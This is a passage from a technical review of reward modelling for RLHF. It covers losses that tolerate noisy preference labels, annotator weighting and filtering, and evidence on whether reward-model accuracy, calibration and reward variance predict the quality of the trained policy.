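−log((1 − e) × P(Δ) + e × P(−Δ))

The bracketed term is the probability of the recorded label after flips, so P(Δ) can match the true preference. Christiano and colleagues used this formula in 2017, assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which is the same as a 5% flip rate. Wang and colleagues' "unbiased reward model" loss is also this formula, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training, with a flip rate that the developer tunes.

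The correction also makes the model less sensitive to labels that strongly contradict its scores. If a label favours an output that the model scores 4 points lower, the slope of the ordinary loss is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. With e set to 20%, the slope of the corrected loss is 0.05, so the label has almost no influence. This helps when the label is a mistake, but it slows learning when the label is right and the model is wrong.

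Developers rarely know the flip rate. Wang and colleagues argue that setting it too high is safe, and prove that the loss still has the right solution when the data are cleaner than assumed. Their proof assumes that everyone prefers the same response in each pair, which makes the correct reward gap unlimited. Suppose instead that 73% of people prefer A, the true flip rate is 20% and the developer sets it to 40%. About 64% of the labels favour A, but the formula can't produce a majority above 60%, so the gap grows without limit when it should be 1. The same happens for a pair on which 98% prefer A, so the model's rewards don't distinguish a mild preference from a strong one.

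A second correction changes the loss and leaves the prediction alone:

((1 − e) × loss(Δ) − e × loss(−Δ)) / (1 − 2e)

This corrected loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss on clean labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues applied it to DPO in 2024 under the name rDPO. The weakness of the corrected loss is that it has no minimum on a single label. With e at 20%, once the gap is large, each extra point of gap lowers the loss by about a third of a point. A network that can memorise individual labels can therefore keep lowering the loss by making its scores more extreme, even on wrong labels.

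Both corrections use one flip rate for the whole dataset, so they can make the reward model less accurate when the flip rate varies between pairs. In the example of long wrong answers, the right answer should lead by 4, but the ordinary loss puts the wrong answer ahead by 0.60. Correcting for the average flip rate of 20% increases the wrong answer's lead to 1.05.

### Symmetric losses

A symmetric loss is one for which loss(Δ) + loss(−Δ) is always the same constant K. With flip rate e, the average loss on a pair is

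(1 − e) × loss(Δ) + e × loss(−Δ) = (1 − 2e) × loss(Δ) + e × K

For some losses, flipping each label with the same probability e multiplies the clean loss by a positive number and adds a constant. The same scores are therefore best with or without the flips, and the developer doesn't need to know e. The simplest example is the sigmoid loss, 1 − P(Δ), which is the probability the model gives to the output the annotator rejected.

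In exchange, the gap between two scores no longer shows how strong the preference is. The average sigmoid loss is lowest at an infinite gap whether 73% or 98% of labels favour A. Nishimori and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama that no symmetric loss can recover the true gaps, but they show that the scores still rank responses in the right order. They also prove that training a policy with a KL penalty on any correctly ordered reward improves on the starting policy. That guarantee is weak, because the improved policy can still be far from the best available. It also assumes unlimited data.

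The losses were tested on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit is the better "output". A network was trained for a hundred passes over 10,000 pairs, then scored on how often it picked the larger digit in new pairs.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry (logistic) | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp (a sigmoid made of straight lines) | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
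| Unhinged (1 − Δ) | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |

With 20% of labels flipped, the ramp loss scored 13 points higher than the ordinary loss on the same data. The labels therefore still contained much of the information, and the model trained with the ordinary loss probably lost it by memorising. Symmetry alone doesn't explain the ramp loss's advantage, because the unhinged loss is also symmetric but scored 12 points lower than the ordinary loss on clean labels and no better than it with 20% flipped.

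### Filtering by confidence

Developers can also drop doubtful comparisons before training. Gao and colleagues used the gold reward to compute each pair's Bradley-Terry probability and kept only pairs above a threshold. When errors were more common on close pairs, a threshold of 0.8 improved the policy at every noise rate, even though it removed more than half the data. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made the policy worse. When errors were equally common on all pairs, filtering didn't help at any threshold.

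The filter failed because it removed comparisons based on how far apart the two outputs were, regardless of which one the label favoured, so it removed right and wrong labels in equal proportion. The confidence scores also came from the gold reward, which a developer doesn't have.

A filter that drops labels contradicting a reward model can remove uniform flips, but it also reinforces that model's mistakes. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong and a first reward model is right on 90% of pairs, with independent errors. Keeping only the labels that match its predictions leaves 74% of the data and cuts the error rate to 2.7%. However, on the 10% of pairs where the first model is wrong, the filter removes every correct label and keeps every incorrect one, so the next model has no correct labels for the pairs where it most needs them.

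Gao and colleagues also tried stronger regularisation, which is meant to stop a network fitting noise. Raising β didn't help and sometimes made results worse. Increasing dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random during training, clearly made them worse.

### Estimating which annotators are reliable

If annotators judge some of the same pairs, a developer can estimate how often each one is right and weight their votes accordingly. An annotator who is right with probability r should get a weight of log(r / (1 − r)). This weight is 2.20 for an annotator who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so one of the first kind outvotes five of the second. Because the right answers are unknown at first, the usual method starts from the majority vote, estimates each annotator's reliability from it, recomputes the answers with those weights, and repeats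 until the estimates stabilize.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, by Huang, Zong and colleagues, combines this idea with a loss that gives more weight to pairs on which annotators agree. The paper reports better results than widely used methods that treat every label alike.

Weighting annotators by reliability assumes that each pair has one right answer and that annotators make mistakes independently. Where tastes differ, someone with consistent minority preferences looks unreliable and loses influence. If most annotators favour long answers, the method will give them more weight than the few who check the facts. Giving less weight to disputed pairs also reduces the influence of the dissenting votes that determine the size of the reward gap between two answers.

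### Using the strength of a preference

Many annotators also record how much better the preferred output is. Afsharrad and colleagues describe three common ways to use this rating. The first subtracts a margin from Δ before computing the loss, for example 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better", so that a strong preference requires a larger gap. The second multiplies the loss on strong preferences by 2 or 3. The third is label smoothing in which s depends on the strength of the preference. It may treat the strongest preference as 95% certain and the weakest as 65%, which correspond to gaps of 2.94 and 0.62. The developer has to choose the numbers in all three methods.

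Afsharrad and colleagues' own method divides the possible gaps between two responses' scores into seven intervals, one for each level of the rating scale, and learns the boundaries along with the scores. The probability that an annotator gives a certain level depends on where the gap lies relative to the boundaries of that level's interval. On RewardBench, the version with the same boundaries in both directions had the best average in three of six combinations of dataset and base model, and one of the older methods did better in the other three.

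They also report that when their model was wrong, it scored the worse output only 0.50 higher on average, against 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. These averages are hard to compare because the two losses put scores on different scales and the new method includes a penalty that keeps the boundaries small. The error counts, 282 for the new method and 433 for the Bradley-Terry model, are better evidence.

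*ResponseRank* infers the strength of a preference from how quickly the annotator answers. It sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones. Sorting each annotator's comparisons separately keeps a fast annotator's choices from all being treated as strong preferences. With one comparison per group, the method reduces to Bradley-Terry. In simulations with about 8% wrong choices, it matched Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. However, the simulated annotators answered quickly only when the choice was easy, and the method would mistake a real annotator's quick click without reading for a strong preference.

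### Checking against a small clean set

None of these methods can detect when most labels on a certain kind of pair are wrong, because the noisy labels alone don't distinguish such an error from a real preference. Detecting it requires labels from a more reliable source. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent such errors by building each score from a few non-negative factors, which leaves less room for superficial cues. But if most annotators favour longer responses, length predicts the labels well and could easily remain as one of the factors.

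A few hundred careful judgements are often enough to reveal a kind of pair on which most labels are wrong. Suppose experts relabel 500 pairs, 125 of which set a long answer against a short one. If the original labels are wrong on 65% of those 125 pairs, the 95% interval for that error rate runs from about 57% to 73%. The developer can then correct for the error on this kind of pair or collect new labels. A developer who didn't think to separate out these pairs would have seen only the average error rate of 20%.

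*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. It works with single outputs labelled good or bad, as when users click "like", and keeps 5% of the labels clean. A small network estimates two flip rates for every output, one for good outputs labelled bad and one for the reverse. The method uses these rates to undo the flips on average. With both rates at 20%, for example, a "good" label counts as 1.33 and a "bad" one as −0.33. The method then measures how far the corrected labels would have to move to match the clean labels on similar outputs, and adjusts the estimated rates to reduce that distance. Finally, it trains the reward model with the second corrected loss above, using each output's own rates.

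The table shows the share of variation in clean test labels that the model explained. A negative figure means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One flip rate for all outputs | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Separate rates for each output | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

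Using a single rate gave about half of the improvement on HelpSteer and a quarter on PKU-SafeRLHF. Policies also benefited from the correction. On HarmBench, which tests how models handle harmful requests, a policy trained with the corrected reward model had a safety score of 0.794, compared with 0.665 without correction.

However, the flips were artificial. Pan and colleagues set each output's flip rate from another reward model's predictions, so the rates followed patterns that a network can learn from the text. Human errors may depend on things that aren't in the text, such as how tired the annotator was. The method also hasn't been extended to comparisons between two outputs.

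### Comparing the robust losses at equal flip rates

Nishimori et al. and Wang et al. both tested DPO and its variants on the Anthropic dialogues. They used versions of the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model and flipped up to 40% of the labels. The table shows Nishimori et al.'s win rates in the 2025 columns and Wang et al.'s in the 2026 columns.

| Method | 2025: 0% | 2025: 20% | 2025: 40% | 2026: 0% | 2026: 20% | 2026: 40% |
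|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| Label smoothing | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 |
| Corrected loss (rDPO) | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 |
| Symmetric loss (sigmoid) | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | – | – | – |
| Corrected prediction | – | – | – | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 |

Label smoothing didn't help in either paper, but most of their other results differ. With 40% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO lost 5 points in one paper and 16 in the other. The corrected loss beat ordinary DPO by 0.1 points in the first and 14.6 in the second.

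The set-ups differ in tuning and evaluation. Nishimori and colleagues gave rDPO the exact rate of added flips and used the same β for every method, while Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method. One paper compared the policy's outputs with reference responses, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The other compared them with the policy's outputs before preference training, using GPT-5 as the judge. Any of these differences could explain part of the disagreement. Tuning looks like a strong candidate, since a correction can be useful at a setting other than the nominal flip rate.

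Chance also affects Wang and colleagues' results. The win rate of IPO, another variant of DPO, rose from 85.6% to 89.3% when they flipped 20% of the labels. Wrong labels don't improve a policy, so differences of up to about 4 points in that table may mean little. The corrected prediction's lead over rDPO is smaller than that in all three columns.

Wang and colleagues also trained separate reward models and used them to choose the best of 20 outputs. For the Llama model, GPT-5 rated the output chosen by an ordinary reward model above an unselected one 80.0% of the time with no added flips, 78.3% with 20% and 69.7% with 40%. Correcting the prediction raised these rates to 81.4%, 78.9% and 72.6%. The improvement was larger on Reddit summaries, from 69.1% to 77.5% at 40% flips. Across both tasks and all flip rates, the corrected prediction averaged 79.4%, while label smoothing and the corrected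 loss both averaged 75.7%, almost the same as no correction (75.5%).

The corrected loss helped Wang and colleagues' DPO runs a great deal but did not help their Llama reward models. In *CleanRM*, it did better on HelpSteer than correcting the prediction, by 0.343 to 0.232. Pan and colleagues stopped training when results on separate data stopped improving, which may have kept the loss's lack of a minimum from harming the network. The published results don't settle which correction is better, so a developer should try both on a clean validation set.

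### More pairs or more labels per pair

With a fixed budget, a developer can label many pairs once or fewer pairs several times. Suppose the budget is 3,000 labels and 20% are wrong. Single labels on 3,000 pairs are then worth about 1,080 clean comparisons, by the formula for how much extra data noise requires. Taking the majority of three labels on 1,000 pairs cuts the error rate to 10.4%, but those pairs are worth only about 630 clean comparisons. If 40% of labels are wrong, the figures are 120 and 88. Single labels are better in both cases, and they cover three times as many prompts.

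Part of the loss comes from reducing three labels to their majority vote. A developer who collects three labels for each comparison should train on all of them, so that the model learns a smaller difference in reward from a two-to-one split than from a unanimous vote.

The calculated advantage of single labels shrinks when the network memorises, because it then copies wrong labels instead of averaging them out. The calculation also assumes that new pairs are free, but in a narrow field with only a few hundred realistic prompts, a developer may only be able to buy extra judgements on the same pairs. Single labels also can't show where annotators disagree. A sensible compromise is to label most pairs once and a random few hundred five times, then have experts judge those few hundred as well.

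### How far injected flips resemble human errors

Researchers inject flips so that they know how many labels are wrong, but the original labels usually contain some errors too, so even the 0% condition is noisy. If 16% of the original labels were already wrong, as the InstructGPT agreement rate would imply for equally hard pairs, then flipping 20% at random would bring the total to 30%, and flipping 40% would bring it to 43%. Wang and colleagues give the same caveat about their own data. Because of these existing errors, the "true" rate that Nishimori and colleagues gave to rDPO was probably too low.

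Injected flips are as likely on obvious pairs as on close ones. Human slips are too, but many human errors fall on close pairs, where the worse output is nearly as good. In this respect, the experiments may overstate the harm from a given error rate. Gao and colleagues, however, found that uniform flips and errors concentrated on close pairs were about equally harmful at the same overall rate. But their gold reward picked a winner for every pair, so choosing at random between two equally good outputs counted as an error half the time.

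The experiments understate the harm from systematic errors, such as a shared preference for long or confident answers, because a larger dataset doesn't average them out. A method that works well when 40% of labels are flipped at random could still fail on a dataset with 10% errors if they all favour the same kind of output, and a policy trained on the resulting reward model would learn to produce that kind of output.

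A more realistic test would have careful annotators rejudge pairs that hurried annotators had already labelled. Comparing reward models trained on each set of labels would show how much the real errors matter. Researchers could then train a third model on the careful labels, flipping enough at random to match the hurried set's error rate. Comparing it with the first two would show how much of the harm comes from the number of errors and how much from their pattern.

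## Checking a reward model before a policy is trained on it

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy on it and ask people whether they prefer the result. This test is common, but each run is expensive and noisy, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. The outcome also depends on the training algorithm and its settings, so a bad policy doesn't prove that the reward model was bad. Researchers can run cheaper checks before training a policy, most commonly by measuring the reward model's accuracy. They disagree about how well these checks, especially accuracy, predict the trained policy's quality.

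### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The easiest check is to measure how often the reward model scores the chosen output higher on comparisons it has not trained on. Developers should hold out all the comparisons for a given prompt together, because a model that has trained on other answers to the same prompt may score better than it would on a new one. They should judge the resulting accuracy against the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy that the noise in the labels allows.

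Two reward models should be compared on the same pairs, and only the pairs on which they disagree affect the gap in accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 300 of 2,000 pairs, with one model matching the label on 170 of these and the other on 130. The gap in accuracy is 40/2,000, or 2 points. Its standard error is about √300/2,000, or 0.9 points, so the gap is probably real. Treating the two accuracies as independent measurements would give a standard error of about 1.4 points and leave the result in doubt.

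A reward model's average accuracy can hide a serious weakness. If a quarter of the prompts are about mathematics, a model that is right on 46% of the mathematics pairs and 78% of the others has the same 70% accuracy as a model that is right on 70% of both. But the first model would teach a policy to write worse mathematics. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the trained policy's quality slightly better than its average did. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) concludes from evidence of this kind that leaderboards should be designed to find shortcomings instead of hiding them in an average.

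Held-out labels come from the same annotators as the training labels, so this check can't reveal an error that the annotators share.

### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people choose each output. To check this, the developer groups held-out pairs by the Bradley-Terry probability of the higher-scoring output, then compares each group's average probability with the share of pairs in which labelers chose that output.

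| Pairs | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| 400 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 200 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of pairs, is 7.8 points in this example. The model is overconfident, and dividing all its scores by a constant greater than 1 would fix much of the problem without changing its accuracy or its best-of-n choices.

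*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* warns that developers who look only at benchmark scores can overlook calibration problems. But in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found that calibration error hardly correlated with the resulting policies' performance (0.17 for best-of-n sampling and 0.06 for reinforcement learning). Calibration could matter more than this result suggests when reinforcement learning includes a KL penalty, which their runs lacked. Inflated reward scores weaken the penalty's effect, so an overconfident reward model lets the policy drift further than the developer intended.

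A reward model can also arbitrarily prefer one of several equally good answers. *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. Suppose a reward model gives red 3.1, green 1.2 and brown 0.9. It ranks both right answers above the wrong one, but green beats brown by only 0.3 points, while red beats green by 1.9. A policy would learn to say "red" much faster than it learned to avoid "brown". The benchmark gives credit when the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

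Like accuracy, calibration can't reveal an error that the annotators share.

### Accuracy on the policy's own outputs

Preference datasets usually compare outputs from several models, and some of those pairs are easy to tell apart. During policy training, the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. A more relevant check than accuracy on the dataset is to sample pairs from that policy, have people judge them, and measure how often the reward model agrees with them. This needs a few hundred new judgements.

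Frick and colleagues avoided collecting new judgements by using questions with checkable answers. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), includes 2,555 prompts from tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, with 32 responses to each from a single language model. The reward model has to score a correct response above an incorrect one to the same prompt. Guessing gets 50%, and the best reward model got 69%. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, one of the largest, got 61% overall and 49% on coding. InternLM2-7B-Reward got 73% on mathematics but 44% on coding, which is worse than guessing.

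It is unclear whether a reward model's accuracy on responses from the policy about to be optimised predicts training results better than its accuracy on a standard benchmark does. When Wen and colleagues replaced RewardBench's responses with ones from that policy, the rank correlation between accuracy and results fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning it rose from 0.61 to 0.65, which is within the margin of error.

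The quality of the responses in each pair mattered more than which model wrote them. For best-of-n sampling, the most informative pairs contained a middling response and a poor one. For reinforcement learning, they contained a very good response and a middling one, presumably because training moves the policy towards responses that score highly. A developer with a small labelling budget could therefore sample many outputs per prompt and use some of the judgements on those the reward model ranks near the top.

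The pairs the developer chooses all come from the current policy. Training will change that policy's outputs, and the developer can use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between reward distributions, to detect when the outputs have changed too much for the earlier results to apply.

### Best-of-n choice

Best-of-n sampling tests the reward model under mild optimisation without training a policy. The developer measures the quality of the responses the reward model picks, using checkable answers or new human judgements.

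The reward model's result should be compared with those of random and perfect choices. Suppose a policy answers 40% of questions correctly on a single attempt, and at least one of 16 attempts is correct on 85% of questions. Choosing among the 16 answers at random would score 40%, and choosing perfectly would score 85%. If the reward model's choices are right 58% of the time, it has captured (58 − 40) / (85 − 40), or 40%, of the possible gain. Repeating this with n = 2, 4, 8 and so on attempts per question shows whether the choices keep improving. On PPE's coding questions, many reward models' choices got worse again as n grew, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the model overrates.

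The check covers only a limited range because choosing the best of n outputs moves the policy by at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats of KL divergence, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 2.5 for n = 32. Frick and colleagues describe the shift at n = 32 as very similar to that of reinforcement learning, but a long reinforcement learning run with a weak KL penalty can go much further. If the policy produces a kind of output that the reward model overrates once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of sets of 16 samples will contain it, but reinforcement learning can make it common.

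### Evidence that accuracy predicts the trained policy

PPE is the only one of the main studies in which people judged the trained policies. Frick and colleagues tested nine leading reward models with one policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the response it scored highest on each prompt ("chosen") with another drawn at random ("rejected"), and trained a copy of the policy on these pairs with DPO. They put the nine trained policies on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

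The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216 on a scale like the one used in chess, and the untrained policy's rating was 1178. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that rated slightly below the untrained policy, though the differences were within the margin of error.

Frick and colleagues compared these ratings with each reward model's results on 16,038 earlier votes from the same site. Accuracy on individual votes was the best predictor of the ratings, with a correlation of 0.77, or 0.80 when they gave more weight to a model's weaker categories. How well a reward model ranked 20 language models overall had almost no correlation with the ratings. Accuracy on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with them, although the researchers had picked models already near the top of RewardBench, where the remaining differences may mean little.

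With nine reward models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also tried many metrics on the same nine models, which makes the best metric look better than it is. Both the test votes and the final votes came from users of one site. If those users overvalue confident formatting, a reward model that also overvalues it will do well on both. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this problem when it says that training and evaluation failures will be correlated. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for style, the correlations with the human preference metrics fell slightly.

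RewardBench 2 studies best-of-n sampling with a much larger sample. Each of its 1,865 prompts, except those in the section on ties, has one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores about 25%. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on it, then used each one to choose the best of 16 responses on seven other tests. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and its average result on those seven tests was 0.87.

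### Where accuracy stopped predicting

Malik and colleagues also used 17 of their reward models to train policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that averaged 54.1 across nine tests before this training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
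| Tulu-based, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tulu-based, different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models did best on the benchmark and in best-of-16 sampling, but they barely improved the policy in PPO. The one with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, produced a policy that scored 54.5. A Tulu-based reward model with a benchmark score of 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2. Lowering the KL penalty did not close the gap.

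Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should share a lineage. This requires more than a shared base model, because Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct count as different lineages even though they started from the same base model and differ only in their later training. The researchers also found that reward models slightly favour outputs from their own base model, but this doesn't fully explain why a different lineage would harm PPO but not best-of-n sampling.

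Across all 17 runs, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without one very poor reward model, which scored 6.1. Among the nine Tulu-based models with matching prompts, the correlation is −0.26, which is no evidence of a relationship with so few points. A reward model evidently has to be good enough, but in this experiment higher scores didn't help above about 50. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to a model from their own policy's lineage, instead of downloading the high-scoring model.

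Wen and colleagues studied the question with synthetic preferences. They trained ten reward models on the same data, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. They used each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they compared a policy optimised for the proxy with one optimised for the gold reward, and measured what share of the possible gain in gold reward the first policy achieved.

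The correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. The 90 combinations come from only ten models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent results would. Random flips are also an easy case for accuracy, since they don't favour one kind of output. Reward models with different systematic errors would probably have been harder to tell apart by accuracy.

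### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, make the stronger claim that a more accurate reward model can give a worse policy. They trained reward models to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers to questions, and saved versions at different points in training. Their accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. The researchers then used these reward models to train three sizes of T5, a family of small language models, with PPO. In each task the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy.

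Three other reward models, rather than people, scored these policies. Their accuracies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, about the same as those of the best versions used in training. Their errors could easily be larger than the differences between good policies. Chen and colleagues also searched many combinations of accuracy and training time for the best result. If all the better reward models were equally useful, chance would usually put the best result at a model other than the most accurate one.

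There may still be a real effect. For relevance and completeness, the reward models that trained the best policies gave more varied scores than the most accurate ones, and varied scores can speed up training. For factuality the scores were less varied, so variation can't explain all three results. The experiment justifies trying a few reward models of similar accuracy, but not deliberately choosing a less accurate one.

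### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*R-Align*, by Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), concerns reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks (74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2, 65.1% and 65.2% on PPE's human votes). Lai and colleagues used each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on eight tests rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but collapsed with RRM-32B.

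Lai and colleagues attribute this to the reasons the judges give for their verdicts. In their example, a user is upset after freezing during a presentation. A judge might correctly favour the sympathetic reply but give its bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained by that judge would learn to write lists. To measure how often judges reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons, they had Gemini-3-Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's reasons matched it. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that failed the check, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

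Judges' accuracy on the benchmarks correlated with the quality of the policies they trained at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The share of verdicts with both the right answer and acceptable reasons correlated with policy quality at 0.92 to 0.96.

RRM-32B accounts for much of this contrast. Among the other six judges, for which the paper tabulates policy scores, accuracy correlates with the policy's average score at 0.81 on HelpSteer3, 0.66 on RewardBench 2 and 0.65 on PPE. The stricter measure still correlates better, at 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92, but the gap is much smaller than with RRM-32B included. The six are all Qwen3 models, like the policy, so RRM-32B's different lineage might also have contributed to the collapse.

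Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged other explanations against them, so the check may penalise valid reasons that Gemini-3-Pro would not have given. Its own correct verdicts failed the check only 2% to 6% of the time. Still, RRM-32B passed every accuracy test and ruined the policy trained on it. An ordinary reward model produces only a number, so it gives no reasons to check. The nearest substitute is to vary one superficial feature at a time, such as the formatting, and see whether the score changes.

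### How far the results conflict

| Study | How the score was used | Reward models | Correlation of accuracy with result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 9 | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-n | 10 | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO, no KL penalty | 10 | 0.64 |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | 17 | 0.72, or 0.21 without the worst |
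| Lai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 6 Qwen3 judges and RRM-32B | 0.22 to 0.38 |

The studies' results are more similar than their conclusions. Frick and colleagues recommend accuracy based on a correlation of 0.77, while Wen and colleagues describe a correlation of 0.75 as weak.

Most of the remaining difference depends on how the policy uses the score. PPE's training method is close to best-of-n sampling, since the reward model selects the output it scores highest from 16 that the untrained policy has already written. Accuracy predicts results well in that setting. The failures come from reinforcement learning, where the policy writes new outputs and the sizes of the score gaps affect what it learns. This could also explain why lineage mattered for Malik and colleagues' PPO runs but did not decide the results in PPE, where a reward model based on InternLM2 trained a better policy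 than one based on Llama-3.1-8B.

The usefulness of accuracy also depends on how much the reward models differ in quality. Accuracy easily separates broken models from working ones, but it is unreliable for choosing among good ones. Before reinforcement learning, developers should use accuracy to discard the bad candidates, then compare the rest in short training runs.

### Perfect ranking with little to learn from

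*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why accuracy is not enough for reinforcement learning. The policy learns from differences between the scores of its outputs. If those scores are nearly equal, it learns slowly even when they rank the outputs perfectly.

Suppose a policy has three possible responses to a prompt. It writes A and B 49.95% of the time each and C 0.1% of the time. One reward model ranks all three correctly but gives A and B nearly the same score. A second clearly separates the scores of A and B but wrongly scores C above B.

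| Output | How often the policy writes it | True reward | Narrow model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.95% | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | 49.95% | 0 | 0.98 | −1 |
| C | 0.1% | −1 | −1.00 | 0 |

The narrow model's accuracy is 100%. The wide model gets two of the three pairs right, or 67%.

In the simplest kind of policy, each output has its own adjustable parameter, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that parameter. One step of training without a KL penalty changes the parameter in proportion to

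probability of the output × (its score − the policy's average score)

The odds of A against B depend on the difference between their parameters. That difference grows at about 0.4995 × (1.00 − 0.98) = 0.01 under the narrow model and 0.4995 × (1 − (−1)) = 1.0 under the wide model. The policy therefore initially learns to prefer A 100 times as fast under the wide model, even though that model is less accurate.

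With a KL penalty, the narrow model produces a worse policy even with unlimited training. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the original odds of A against B by exp(gap/β). If A and B start out equally likely and β is 0.05, a gap of 0.02 multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the policy writes A only 60% of the time. With a gap of 2, it writes A almost always. For best-of-n sampling, the narrow model would be the better choice because only the order of the scores matters.

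Razin and colleagues measure the separation by the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs drawn from the policy. Here it is 0.004 for the narrow model and 1.0 for the wide one. They prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance to a thousandth multiplies the bound by ten. The actual time can be much longer.

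Razin and colleagues also prove that training on a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training on one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The proof covers policies like the one in the example and assumes exact updates, whereas real training estimates them from samples. They report that experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory, and that training on a proxy with higher variance sometimes produced a better policy than training on the true reward.

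The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If another policy produced C half the time, the narrow model would separate that policy's outputs well. This is one possible reason for the lineage effect in RewardBench 2.

Measuring the variance of a reward model's scores requires no human labels. The developer samples perhaps 16 outputs per prompt, scores them, and computes the variance within each prompt. To compare reward models, the developer first puts their scores on the same scale, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100. High variance alone doesn't show that a reward model is good, since a model that scores outputs at random also has high variance. The variance is useful for choosing between models that are similarly accurate.

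### Distance from a reference reward

Sometimes the developer has a reference reward to compare the reward model with, such as the hand-written reward of a simulated task or a larger reward model. The average difference between the two sets of scores can be a badly misleading measure of how well they agree. Suppose three outputs have reference scores of 3, 2 and 1. A reward model that scores them 30, 20 and 10 is off by 18 points on average, but it ranks them correctly and keeps their scores in the same proportions. A model that scores them 2.4, 2.6 and 1 is off by only 0.4 points on average, but it scores the second-best output highest, so a policy trained on it would learn to produce that output.

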